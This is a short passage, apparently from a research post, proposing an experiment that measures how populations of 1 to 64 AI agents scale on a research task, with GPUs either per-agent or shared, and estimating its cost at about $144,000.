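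The result would also depend on computing power. If each agent has its own GPU, the experiment measures the effect of increasing labour and computing power together. If all the agents share a fixed number of GPUs, it measures what a laboratory gains from extra AI labour when computing power limits the number of experiments. Ability could have a different exponent in each case, so both versions are worth running.

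A small version looks affordable. Testing populations of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents three times with each of two models would take 510 agents in total. At the $282 per attempt that Jaffe and Sherburn paid for Opus 5.5, that comes to about $144,000 for one task. Some forecasts assume hundreds of thousands of agents, but 64 would be enough to show whether the stronger model's advantage shrinks between one agent and 64.
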